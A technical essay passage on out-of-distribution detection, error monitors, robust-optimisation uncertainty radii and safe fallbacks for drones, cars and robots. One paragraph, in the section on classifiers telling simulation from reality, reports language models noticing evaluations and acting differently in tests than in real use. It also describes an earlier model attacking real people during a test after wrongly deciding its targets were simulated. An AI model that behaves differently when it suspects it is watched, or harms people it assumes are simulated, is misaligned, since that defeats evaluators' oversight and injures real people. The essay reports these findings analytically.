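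Detection is easier to learn if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every normal one. The algorithm can then draw a ball of radius $\tau$ around each normal example and accept whatever falls inside a ball. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the normal region. If that region has a known maximum size, engineers can also calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Both results also hold without a known gap if the normal and unfamiliar distributions are separated and the probability density of either one changes smoothly enough. If the normal inputs spread continuously over a region without dents or holes, detection is learnable only in the looser sense, even if the region's maximum size is known.

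Even where engineers can fix the number of examples in advance, it may be enormous. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the gap $\tau$ is 0.1. Covering the whole space with a grid takes examples in about 200 cells for two features, but about $10^{15}$ cells for ten. Image networks commonly use several hundred features. Real images occupy only a small part of that space, so detectors can work with far less data than a full grid would require. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such favourable structure, in real data and in the benchmarks, may explain why detectors do better in practice than the theory predicts. But $\tau$ describes dangers that nobody has met yet, so engineers cannot measure it from normal data.

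Any score that turns an input into a single number also misses some changes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends a theorem that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021. If different inputs can share a score, several distributions can produce the same scores as the normal one. For example, if the score is average brightness, replacing every street scene with a plain grey picture of equal brightness leaves the scores unchanged. According to a theorem in *GradPCA* (2025), every detector has some unfamiliar distribution on which it does no better than guessing.

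These results concern the worst case, and a drone will meet only some of the distributions they allow, so they do not prove that a given detector will miss a given gust. They do rule out the strongest claim for detection, that it protects against dangers engineers know nothing about. Detection always requires some assumption about those dangers, and engineers have to test by experiment whether that assumption is reasonable.

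### Label uncertainty and feature distance

Most of the scores described earlier come from networks trained only to sort familiar inputs into classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a basic mistake. Scores such as maximum softmax probability measure how unsure a network is about which familiar label to choose, while scores such as Mahalanobis distance measure how far an input's features lie from those in training. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

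To show the problem, the team trained a network to classify small images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. Its features for pictures of dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, because it had learned only what distinguishes cats from vehicles. Mahalanobis distance barely separated the dogs from the familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

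To find out whether a better scoring formula could help, the team tested how much information the features contained. They used networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On the networks' features they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both normal and unfamiliar images, which no real detector has. The oracle still could not cleanly separate new normal images from new unfamiliar ones that resembled ImageNet photographs. Even with the largest network, pre-trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect.

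Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a linear oracle can divide the features only with a flat boundary, and a more flexible classifier might do better. Encouragingly, the features of the largest network contained most of the necessary information, though ordinary detectors did not make full use of it. On four smaller networks, detection by Mahalanobis distance improved by over 10 points on average when the team kept only the feature directions that worked best for the unfamiliar dataset in question. But the directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar data to expect.

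Scores based on uncertainty gave false alarms on familiar images and missed unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, which makes a network's label prediction uncertain even though nothing in them is unfamiliar. The scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

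Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

- Training the network to be unsure about a set of example outliers helped on most benchmarks. It also cut accuracy by over 10% on images with harmless changes, which a robot should be able to handle.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the unfamiliar examples in training resembled the ones in the test.
- Methods that measure disagreement among plausible models, as ensembles do, can become less useful as normal data accumulate, because the plausible models converge.

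Estimating how probable an input is, as generative models do, is not enough for reliable detection, although it looks like a more principled approach. Li and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example. Normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A very bad model, with its curve centred far to the left, gives 0.92 because it assigns lower probability to inputs further to the right. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, the bad model would score 0.08. In this example, doing better than the perfect model requires knowing which side the unfamiliar inputs are on.

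All of these experiments concern image labels, but a car that brakes for both cats and dogs drives just as well if it confuses them. The operator needs to know whether the system is about to act wrongly.

### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly. They propose that monitors aim to reject all other inputs, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. Scope depends on the particular network, so two networks trained on the same data can need different monitors.

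The distinction also avoids an argument about what counts as "in distribution". When the team brightened a set of small images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. Anyone with the right labels can count the errors at each step, even though nobody can say at which step the images leave the distribution.

The team then asked how much safety a perfect OOD detector would provide. They paired each of 27 unfamiliar datasets with two network designs, giving 54 scenarios. The datasets contained new classes, altered images or adversarial attacks. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that rejected all of these and accepted the rest. In the median scenario with new classes, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share under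 altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The share of errors that an OOD detector misses depends heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and on every input from a new class. If 1% of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes, the network makes 100 errors on these and 495 on the familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector would flag only the new-class inputs and so miss 83% of the errors. Benchmarks with many unfamiliar images therefore make detection look more useful than it would be in a system that rarely receives them.

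Guérin and colleagues also found that six monitors ranked differently when judged by how well they spotted unfamiliar images than when judged by errors caught. They raised the average share of errors caught by one monitor from 75% to 77% by leaving out training images that the network had misclassified.

Progress on error detection since then has been slow. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 20 methods on ImageNet classifiers under 75 combinations of artificial damage and severity, plus two collections of difficult images. Its proposed method, CANARY, removes the main directions of variation from an image's features, since the softmax already reflects these. It then measures how far the remaining features are from those of training images of the predicted class and combines this distance with the maximum softmax probability. The table gives the average AUROC for separating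 right answers from wrong ones on three of the networks.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The scores designed for unfamiliar inputs did worse than the simplest score, and Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on one network. CANARY matched or beat maximum softmax probability in 382 of 385 tests on the main measure, but it gained less than 0.01 in average AUROC on each of these networks. Shin and Kim say it cannot detect an error if the input really looks typical of the wrong class, as the dogs did.

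An AUROC of 0.85 is well below what the drone needs. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch about 43% of errors. Catching 90% at the same false-alarm rate would take an AUROC of about 0.98.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) report a result close to that level from aviation in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They trained a network to locate four reference points on a runway, broke its internal features down into 512 components, and built a monitor that checks whether components linked to runways are active. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 using only 34 components. However, the test measured how well it could tell image crops that contained the runway from crops that left out all four of its corners. A landing system also has to detect when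 it has located a visible runway wrongly. The network's median error on test images was 1.9 pixels but its mean error was 4.4, so some errors were large, and the team notes that errors above two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres. The experiment does not show whether the monitor would flag those images. Dario and colleagues did count wrong detections in the runway test described earlier, and a network monitor based on the same general idea caught only a fifth of them.

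### More jaywalkers at night

Like the crowded streets in the earlier example, some changes are invisible to any monitor that judges one input at a time, even an excellent one. Suppose a self-driving car fails in 10% of its encounters with people who cross the road illegally at night, and in 0.01% of all other encounters. In the simulator, night-time jaywalkers make up 1% of encounters, so the total failure rate is

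$$0.01 \times 10\% + 0.99 \times 0.01\% \approx 0.11\%$$

The company then extends its service to a district with many bars, where jaywalkers make up 5% of encounters. The failure rate becomes

$$0.05 \times 10\% + 0.95 \times 0.01\% \approx 0.51\%$$

Failures are now more than four times as common, but an anomaly detector has nothing unusual to flag, because every person on the road looks like somebody in the training data.

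A monitor that predicts errors would reduce the damage but would not reveal the change. If it catches 40% of failures before the move, it will catch 40% afterwards, because its decision depends only on the current encounter. Uncaught failures would rise from 0.07% to 0.31%, the same factor as without the monitor. A monitor that stopped the car for every night-time jaywalker would prevent these failures, but it would have to do so in the old district too. Engineers who knew about the hazard could have written that rule without a detector.

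### Replies from defenders of detection

A detector could instead test batches of inputs, which fits a suggestion by Guérin and colleagues that being out-of-distribution is a property of a set, not a single image. Suppose the company counts jaywalkers in every batch of 100 night and day encounters and raises an alarm at four or more. If the old rate of 1% still holds, a batch has a 1.8% chance of raising a false alarm. If the rate has risen to 5%, a batch has a 74% chance of raising a correct alarm. The car would then fail about 0.5 times per batch, so the company would often learn of the change before a failure.

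This works because someone chose to count jaywalkers. If the company tracked 100 kinds of encounter, each making up 1% of the total, the same rule would raise about two false alarms per batch. Raising the threshold to seven would keep the chance of any false alarm below 1%, but the rule would then detect the extra jaywalkers in only 23% of batches.

Engineers can avoid the list by applying a test to the scores of a general detector. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) does this with a sequential test. In its image experiment, the test received at most 50 clean images for calibration and then a stream of 5,000 damaged ones, each reduced to a single number measuring the network's uncertainty. Such a test can detect an increase in jaywalkers only if the network's uncertainty about them differs from its uncertainty about people on a crossing. Otherwise,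 the scores will stay the same while failures increase.

Another option is to let the alarm threshold adapt to recent inputs, which would stop a slightly grainy camera from setting off constant alarms. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on this when nobody labels the inputs. A cluster of high scores might be harmless drift, or it might be real trouble, and the two can look identical. If a share $\pi$ of recent inputs is unfamiliar and the detector must still keep false alarms below $\alpha$ in case the drift is harmless, then in the worst case it can keep only a fraction

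$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

of the detecting power it would have if it knew which inputs were normal. With $\pi$ at 10% and $\alpha$ at 5%, that is about 34%.

Defenders also point out that engineers can monitor the dynamics as well as the images. A monitor that compares predicted and actual movement could react to the wind that the depth images did not show in the experiments of Farid and colleagues. This is a good answer to changes in dynamics, but it does not help with jaywalkers, because the car moves as it always did. It also works only once the system is moving in the new conditions. *Learning to Test* (2026) considers an operator who has recorded motion under old conditions and knows only what the new conditions will be. Suppose two drones fly identically in winds of up to 5 metres per second, but only one is stable in stronger winds. If the operator recorded them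 only in the weaker winds and the new site often has stronger ones, no test on the recordings can tell the drones apart. A test that wrongly rejects the stable drone 5% of the time will reject the unstable one at most 5% of the time. The operator needs some assumption that links behaviour in weak wind to behaviour in strong wind, such as a physical model of the drone.

The third reply is to measure errors directly, as the performance-based detectors described earlier do. They can detect any change that increases errors, whatever its cause, including the jaywalkers, but they are slow. An alarm at four or more failures in 900 encounters has the same 1.8% false-alarm rate as the jaywalker count and detects the rise about two times in three. It needs nine times as many encounters as the jaywalker count, and the car fails about 4.6 times on average during them. Counting near misses would shorten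 the delay, provided near misses become more common when failures do.

### What evidence would settle the question

The disagreement is largely about how often real failures happen on inputs that look unusual. If most do, better detectors could prevent them, but if most happen in familiar situations, even a perfect OOD detector would make little difference. An operator could find out by sorting every failure and near miss from a fleet over a fixed period into unfamiliar inputs, changed dynamics, ordinary errors on familiar inputs, and familiar situations that had become more common. None of the experiments in this section provides such a record. They use photographs or images of simulated landings, and the researchers chose the changes themselves.

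To test a detector directly, an operator would fix its threshold on normal data beforehand, run it silently on the real system, and count how many failures it flagged. The operator would also compare the result with an alarm that went off equally often at random, which would have exposed the weak monitors in the runway study. A test with 29 independent failures could be enough. If the detector flagged all of them, the operator could say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of failures of that kind. If it missed one, the same claim would require 46 failures. At the jaywalker district's failure rate of 0.51%, 29 failures would take about 5,700 encounters, and a company could use near misses or a closed track to avoid most of the harm.

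Such a test would show whether the assumption of nine gusts in ten is reasonable under the conditions tested. By the theorems above, it could not establish that figure for every future change, so the operator would have to repeat the test as conditions changed.

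## Can the size of the gap be known in advance?

The proofs behind a DRO certificate assume that the deployment distribution lies inside the ambiguity set. A sceptic can therefore accept every formula of the second view and still question how the radius was chosen.

### What the usual rules cover

The usual rules for choosing the radius are meant for people who already have a sample from the real distribution, such as a shopkeeper with past sales records. Those records differ from the real distribution only by chance, and the difference shrinks as records accumulate. The radius has to be just large enough to cover that difference.

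For a pass-or-fail outcome, a common approximate rule sets the KL radius at 95% confidence to

$$r = \frac{3.84}{2N}$$

where $N$ is the number of runs and 3.84 is the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For the earlier policy that failed in 1% of simulated runs and 3% of real ones, the KL divergence is 0.013. With 100 simulated runs the rule gives a radius of 0.019, which happens to be enough. With 3,000 runs it gives 0.00064, about 20 times too small, and with 300,000 runs the radius is about 2,000 times too small.

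Wasserstein radii have similar rules. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) uses one for moving obstacles around a robot. From $N$ independent observations, its formula gives a radius for which the Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. The radius shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. The formula assumes that extreme values are very rare, and its constants depend on how rare. Such radii shrink slowly if each observation consists of many numbers. For the Wasserstein distance of order 1, halving the radius takes four times as many observations if each is a single number, but about a thousand times as many if each consists of ten.

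The rule suits obstacles that the robot's own sensors observe. If the observations come from a simulator, it covers only part of the distance that matters. Let $P$ be the nominal distribution, $\hat P_N$ a sample of $N$ simulated runs and $Q$ the deployment distribution. Then

$$W_1(Q, \hat P_N) \;\le\; W_1(Q, P) + W_1(P, \hat P_N)$$

The rule limits the last term, which is the sampling error. The term before it is the simulator's error, which does not depend on $N$.

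The size of the gap cannot be determined from simulated data alone. An engineer who uses one simulator for a calm site and for a site with the unmodelled gust has the same simulated data for both, so any rule based only on these data gives both the same radius. SPiDR relies on disagreement between simulators, but this cannot reveal the gust if all the simulators leave it out.

### Events that the simulator never produces

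With some distances, even a huge radius leaves reality outside the set. The KL ball, which excludes every event that the simulator never produces, is the main example. This matters in practice because KL balls are popular in robust reinforcement learning, where their dual formula is easy to compute. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, use it to calculate the worst-case value of the next state:

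$$\max_{\beta > 0}\; -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_0}\!\left[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\right] - \beta\epsilon$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state $s'$, and $\epsilon$ is the radius, also called the robustness budget. The average is over next states that the simulator $P_0$ produces. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 in 98% of simulated cases and to one worth 50 in the other 2%, while in reality it sometimes leads to a crash worth 0. As the budget grows, the worst-case value falls until it reaches 50, at a budget of about 3.9. It falls no further at larger budgets, so training does not account for the crash, which the simulator never produces.

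The extreme case is a simulator with no randomness. MuJoCo, the physics engine Satheesh and colleagues used in their experiments, always gives the same next state for the same state and command unless users add noise. The KL ball around a single certain outcome contains only that outcome, whatever the budget, so the exact worst-case value equals the ordinary value. A larger budget can then change training only through approximation errors, for example if the neural network that estimates $\beta$ settles on a value above zero.

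Engineers can add noise to the simulator so that more events become possible, but the distances then become very large. If the simulated position has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and the real drone ends up 10 centimetres to one side, the KL divergence is 10²/2, or 50. An opponent allowed a divergence of 50 could make any event certain if its simulated probability is above about 2 in 10²².

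### When a classifier can tell simulation from reality

Total variation does allow for events that the simulator never produces, but it has the opposite weakness. An engineer can train a classifier to tell simulated observations from real ones and test it on new examples of both. Its balanced accuracy $a$ is the average of its accuracy on simulated and on real observations. Let $A$ be the event that the classifier answers "real". Then

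$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \;\ge\; Q(A) - P(A) \;=\; 2a - 1$$

If the classifier's balanced accuracy is 99%, the total variation distance is at least 0.98. The drone whose certificate limits crashes to 0.1% in simulation would then have a robust limit of 98.1%, which is too high to be useful. Other distances that reweight runs do little better. The Hellinger distance would be at least 0.89, and the certificate of Weber and colleagues then allows a failure rate of 97%. If the classifier is right on 99% of each kind of run, the KL divergence is at least 4.5, which allows a failure rate of 73%.

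A little camera grain would be enough for a classifier to reach 99% accuracy, even though the policy might not react to the grain at all. The bound therefore means that we can't use a total variation ball over camera images to prove that the drone won't crash, but it doesn't mean that the drone will crash.

Poor accuracy shows only that this classifier, trained on these examples, detected no difference, so the distance may not be small. If one real flight in a thousand meets an unmodelled gust, a sample of 200 real flights has an 82% chance of including no such flight.

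Tests of large language models have a similar problem, because a model may notice that it is in a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This doesn't show that it can reliably recognise a test, because a model that was equally suspicious in ordinary use would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an earlier model attacked real people during a test. They found that in re-creations of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

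Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports an OpenAI comparison in which six models voiced suspicion of being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of roughly comparable real ones. For each model, the rates differ by at least 33.5 percentage points, so the total variation distance between tests and real use is at least about 0.34. The models also respected warnings 10 to 37 points less often in tests than in real use, so on this measure the tests made them look worse than they were.

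### The price of a large radius

An engineer who cannot measure the gap might choose an uncertainty set with a radius so large that it almost certainly contains reality. The policy must then perform well under many conditions that do not occur.

Satheesh and colleagues compared the effect of different robustness budgets on reward in four simulated robots. They trained policies with PPO in three ways: without robustness, with a large fixed budget, and with a budget that started small and grew during training. They then tested the policies under conditions that were absent from training. In one test, a random action replaced the policy's own 10% of the time. In another, each physical parameter changed by up to 50% in either direction. The table shows the average reward over five training runs.

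| Robot | Random actions: ordinary | Fixed large budget | Growing budget | Changed physics: ordinary | Fixed large budget | Growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 790 | 353 | 963 | 416 | 267 | 474 |
| Walker2d | 1,048 | 426 | 1,085 | 611 | 293 | 636 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,168 | 1,158 | 1,834 | 386 | 478 | 935 |
| Humanoid | 588 | 500 | 680 | 127 | 128 | 215 |

A cautious policy normally gives up some reward in familiar conditions to gain more in unfamiliar ones. But on Hopper and Walker2d, policies with a large fixed budget did much worse than ordinary ones even in altered conditions. Satheesh and colleagues explain that a large budget makes every option look bad from the start, so the program has little to learn from. The averages are uncertain, since the 95% interval for Hopper with a fixed budget and random actions runs from about 24 to 682.

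The growing budget avoids much of this damage. The average of $\beta$ measures how much worst-case reward the policy loses for each small increase in the budget. A high average slows or reverses the growth, while another term pulls the budget towards its target. These effects can balance before the budget reaches the target, leaving the final policy trained against a smaller ambiguity set than the engineer chose. The team's theorem bounds the resulting loss, but the bound does not shrink to zero with longer training.

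A better training schedule also does not settle which target budget to use. Satheesh and colleagues acknowledge that the budget has no intuitive link to the task, and their results do not show which budget corresponds to a 50% error in the physics.

A larger comparison is more favourable to robust training. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts 17 robust methods and 6 standard ones into one software library. Its main comparison tests 20 of these methods under 220 altered conditions, with scores scaled so that fixed reference results for each task count as 0 and 100. Robust methods led at all four levels of severity, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, and both groups' scores fell. These averages do not measure DRO alone, because some of the robust methods train against the worst case in a set, while others use domain randomisation,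 an opponent that pushes the robot, or generated data.

The kind of shift mattered as well as its size. A method's intended purpose did not reliably predict where it did best. Domain randomisation did best on altered dynamics and on delays, and a method designed for corrupted observations also did best on corrupted actions. Under several shifts at once, the strongest method that learns by interacting with a simulator and the strongest that learns from fixed data each fell below half of its normal score. A single radius gives an engineer little guidance about which of these shifts the policy can handle.

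Robustness does not always reduce performance. In a simulated task of opening a drawer, SPiDR and domain randomisation both reached 99.6% of the possible performance. SPiDR kept the robot's joints within their safety limit in 84% of episodes, while domain randomisation did not do so in any.

### Why DRO once looked no better than ordinary training

Early work on neural networks gave DRO a poor reputation. In 2018 Hu, Niu and colleagues showed that for classification, DRO over an f-divergence ball often produces the same classifier as ordinary training. This happens because, as in the drone examples, the worst-case failure rate over a KL or total variation ball depends only on the simulated failure rate and rises with it. DRO therefore chooses the policy with the fewest simulated failures, as ordinary training would, and changes only the certificate.

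In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues described another cause, which is that large networks can fit nearly every training example, leaving the opponent no large losses to emphasise. DRO over known groups of examples did much better on the worst group when the team kept the networks from fitting the training data so closely, either by regularising them strongly or by ending training early.

These results are a poor guide to robots today. A Wasserstein opponent accounts for near misses, so two policies with equal failure rates can have different worst cases. An opponent that acts at every step can exploit differences between states long before a run fails, which is why robust training chose the road over the towpath in the earlier example. The RobustRLlib results also show that robust methods now differ measurably from ordinary training, and the results with large fixed budgets show that this difference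 can be harmful if the radius is wrong.

### Measuring only what matters to the task

Defenders of DRO reply that engineers should not measure the gap over raw images. In RobustRLlib's test of a vision-language-action model that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, the strongest blur changed the camera image by only 13% but cut performance to a third of normal. Brightening changed the image seven times as much and barely reduced performance. Ranking these two shifts by the distance between images would therefore put them in the wrong order.

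Dynamics have the same problem. Ben Recht writes in *Reticulating Splines*, notes on a graduate seminar, that nobody knows how accurate a simulator needs to be. Two systems can respond almost identically to the same commands yet behave very differently once a controller reacts to them. A controller can also make systems with very different responses behave alike.

Suppose a controller corrects a drone's sideways error $e$ at each step by $k$ times the error it measures. In the simulator the correction acts at once, so $e_{t+1} = e_t - k e_t$, and with $k = 1.2$ each error is a fifth as large as the previous one. If the real motors respond one step late, then $e_{t+1} = e_t - k e_{t-1}$, and the error grows about a hundredfold in 50 steps. Someone flying the drone with slow, fixed commands would hardly notice the delay. If the real motors instead react at once but are 20% weaker than the simulated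 ones, the error shrinks faster than in the simulator, to 4% of its previous size at each step. In RobustRLlib, delays reduced a simulated walking robot's score by about two-thirds.

Engineers can therefore measure the distance over a quantity closer to failure, such as the clearance from obstacles or the total cost of a run, as Vincent and colleagues do. The total variation distance between real and simulated values of such a quantity cannot be larger than the distance between the full runs, so the radius cannot grow. If real and simulated clearances were similar, the bound could still be useful even when a classifier recognises real images with 99% accuracy.

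This works well for one fixed policy, but the distance depends on the policy. A faster policy might make a harmless delay dangerous, and the engineer would have to measure again. The most relevant quantity is whether the run failed, and its total variation distance is the difference between the real and simulated failure rates. An engineer who knew that difference would not need a radius. Recht writes, "Your model needs to be perfect in exactly the right places," and adds that it is usually impossible to know those places in advance.

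### Estimating the radius from real runs

A few real runs can supply what the simulator lacks. Suppose an engineer records the cost of 200 real flights and compares them with a very large number of simulated ones. At 95% confidence, the sampling error in the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 200}} \approx 0.087$$

The engineer therefore has to allow for a gap of almost 9 percentage points even if the real and simulated costs match perfectly. Reducing the radius to 0.02 takes about 3,700 real flights. If all of those flights succeeded, the engineer could conclude from the count alone, without any simulator, that the crash rate is below 0.1%, so estimating the radius this way saves no real flights for a single policy.

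Wasserstein distances need fewer runs if the gap consists of small, regular errors. If a drone's distance from its planned path typically varies by 10 centimetres, the sampling error in the average over 200 flights is about 0.7 centimetres. Rare events are again the difficulty. A gust that carries one flight in a thousand 20 metres off course adds 2 centimetres to the Wasserstein distance, but 200 flights will probably not include it. Hakobyan and colleagues use a rule that excludes such gusts by assuming that extremes are very rare, and engineers would have to justify that assumption on other grounds.

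Reusing flight data could reduce the amount of testing needed. Every flight contains thousands of control steps, and at each one an engineer can compare the simulator's prediction with the real motion. The error measured per step can in principle be applied to many policies, as long as they stay in conditions like the recorded ones.

But Recht also points out that data from a system under control cannot fully identify its dynamics, and an expensive robot always runs with its low-level controllers switched on for safety. Suppose the real motion follows $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t$ and the controller always sets $u_t = -x_t$. The recordings then reveal only the difference $a - b$. A system with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ produces the same recordings as one with $a = 2.5$ and $b = 2$, because both halve the error at every step. If a new policy doubles the correction, to $u_t = -2x_t$, the error in the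 first system disappears in one step, while in the second it grows by half at every step and changes sign. An engineer could measure a radius of zero with the old controller, and the robot could still crash with the new one. Adding small random commands while recording would distinguish the two systems, if the operator accepts the risk.

### Controllers that keep the gap small

Another approach is to make the real system follow the nominal model closely enough for a chosen radius to hold. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) does this with an adaptive controller, which estimates disturbances during use and compensates for them. The method builds on L1 adaptive control, which engineers have flown on a small-scale NASA test aircraft and a Learjet.

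In the version that Hakobyan and colleagues use, the real system moves according to

$$dX_t = \big(A X_t + B\,(U_t + \Lambda(t, X_t))\big)\,dt + \text{noise}$$

where $X_t$ is the state, $U_t$ is the command, and the engineer knows $A$ and $B$. The unknown term $\Lambda$ stands for everything that the nominal model leaves out of the average motion, such as wind or a worn motor. The noise may also differ from the model. Since $\Lambda$ enters the equation in the same place as the command, a command of $-\Lambda$ would cancel it.

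The controller approximates this cancellation. A predictor calculates how the state should change, and the controller compares the prediction with the measured state every millisecond. It estimates the unknown push from the difference, smooths the estimate with a filter, and subtracts the result from the ordinary command. With the filter setting in the experiments, and ignoring the short measurement delay, the correction cancels about 63% of a steady push within 20 milliseconds and over 99% within 100 milliseconds.

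The theorem then guarantees that the real distribution of states always stays within a known Wasserstein distance $\rho_x$ of the nominal one. The engineer does not need samples from the real distribution, which is useful because a controller observes only one state at each moment, a single draw from a changing distribution.

The guarantee replaces the unknown radius with assumptions about the disturbance:

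- The unknown push must not change too abruptly as the state or the time changes. A wheel that rolls from dry road onto ice breaks this condition.
- The motors must be able to counter the push. The formula puts no limit on the size of the correction, but real motors have one.
- The controller must measure the state correctly, so the guarantee does not cover errors in a camera or a position sensor.
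- In the planning version, the nominal model must be linear.

These assumptions are still claims about the real world, but engineers may find them easier to check than a distance between two unknown distributions. For example, they can measure a motor's maximum thrust on a test bench.

Hakobyan and colleagues add a planner that avoids moving obstacles. Its radius is $\rho_x$ plus a second radius for the obstacles, set by the sampling rule described earlier. Whenever the planner finds a plan, the probability of a collision at the next planning instant is at most 5%, with high confidence over the obstacle data. If the radius has order 2, this requires a typical clearance of about 4.5 times the radius in the 5% of predicted situations that come closest to an obstacle. The guarantee covers each instant separately, so the risk can add up over a run.

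The team tested the planner on a simulated robot that followed four paths among moving obstacles, with 100 runs per path. Without the adaptive controller, the robot failed in 8%, 24%, 44% and 86% of runs, because the planner allowed for errors in the obstacles but not in its own robot. Failures included collisions and runs in which the robot was left without a workable plan. With the adaptive controller, it failed in none of the runs on three paths and in 1% on the fourth.

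The team used the certified radius only as a starting point, then tuned it to 0.02 or 0.04 to balance caution and performance. The experiments show that adaptation helps, but because of this tuning they do not show that a planner using the certified radius would leave the robot enough room to move.

### How to test a radius

An engineer can test the second view's premise by writing down the distance, the radius and the resulting limit before the first real run. Suppose the limit is a crash rate of 0.8%, as for the drone with a KL radius of 0.01, and the drone then crashes 5 times in 200 real flights. A drone within the limit would crash that often only about 2% of the time, so reality almost certainly lay outside the set. Few crashes would not prove that reality was inside the set, since it could differ greatly from the simulator in ways that don't cause crashes, but the limit would still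 have served its purpose.

Tests on one robot cannot show whether a method for choosing radii is reliable. If the method's limits on the failure rate held in 59 independent transfers from simulation to reality, researchers could say with 95% confidence that it works at least 95% of the time. The transfers would need different robots, sites and simulators, because tests with the same simulator share its errors. Each limit would also have to be tighter than the limit obtained by counting failures in the real runs used to choose the radius. Otherwise the engineer would not need the ambiguity set.

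The robot experiments in this section all took place in simulation, and none tested a radius in this way. SPiDR's trials on real robots came closer, but the team tuned the penalty on real results. A fair test would also train a new policy after fixing the radius and check whether the limit still holds for it. If engineers must measure the radius again for every policy, it offers little advantage over testing each policy directly.

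## Does an alarm come in time, and is there a safe response?

An alarm prevents harm only if enough time remains to act and a safe action exists. The calculation in which the drone's crash rate fell from 2.1% to about 0.3% assumed both, because it treated every gust that the detector recognised as ending in a safe landing.

### The time budget

Counting from the moment a dangerous condition begins, an alarm can help only if

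$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{safe}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time until the alarm, $t_{\text{safe}}$ is the time from the alarm to a safe state, including any delay in handing over control, and $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time until the damage happens.

Suppose a drone needs half a second to stop, and its detector checks ten images a second. To reduce false alarms, the detector raises an alarm only after three high scores in a row, which takes up to 0.3 seconds. The drone then needs up to 0.8 seconds to detect the problem and stop. If one high score were enough, it would need at most 0.6 seconds, but false alarms would stop it more often.

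For a vehicle that brakes, the time left for detection is easier to work out from distances, because braking delays the collision. Suppose a drone can first see a wire from 12 metres away and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second it needs 10 metres to stop, which leaves 2 metres, or 0.2 seconds, for detection. At 5 metres per second it needs 2.5 metres to stop, which leaves 1.9 seconds for detection. Flying slowly in unfamiliar places can therefore help more than a faster detector. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that a drone avoid aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data.

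### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot must always choose some action, even when a monitor indicates that its model is unreliable. For a robot arm, the choice is often easy, because it can leave an unfamiliar object alone or stop and wait for a person.

An aircraft in flight cannot freeze, so its fallback has to be another way of flying, perhaps with the same faulty sensor. A landing aircraft can climb away and try again, but only while it has the height and fuel. A delivery drone can land almost anywhere, but Sinha and colleagues warn that a sensing failure must not lead it to land on a busy road. They therefore want engineers to design the monitor, the decision-making and the fallback together, and they describe certifying the combination for a system like the drone as broadly understudied.

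A car is somewhere in between, because stopping is safe in a car park and dangerous on a fast road. In 2026 more than 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, because of what police called a system malfunction. AP reported that some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic, though nobody was hurt.

### Freezing a robot arm

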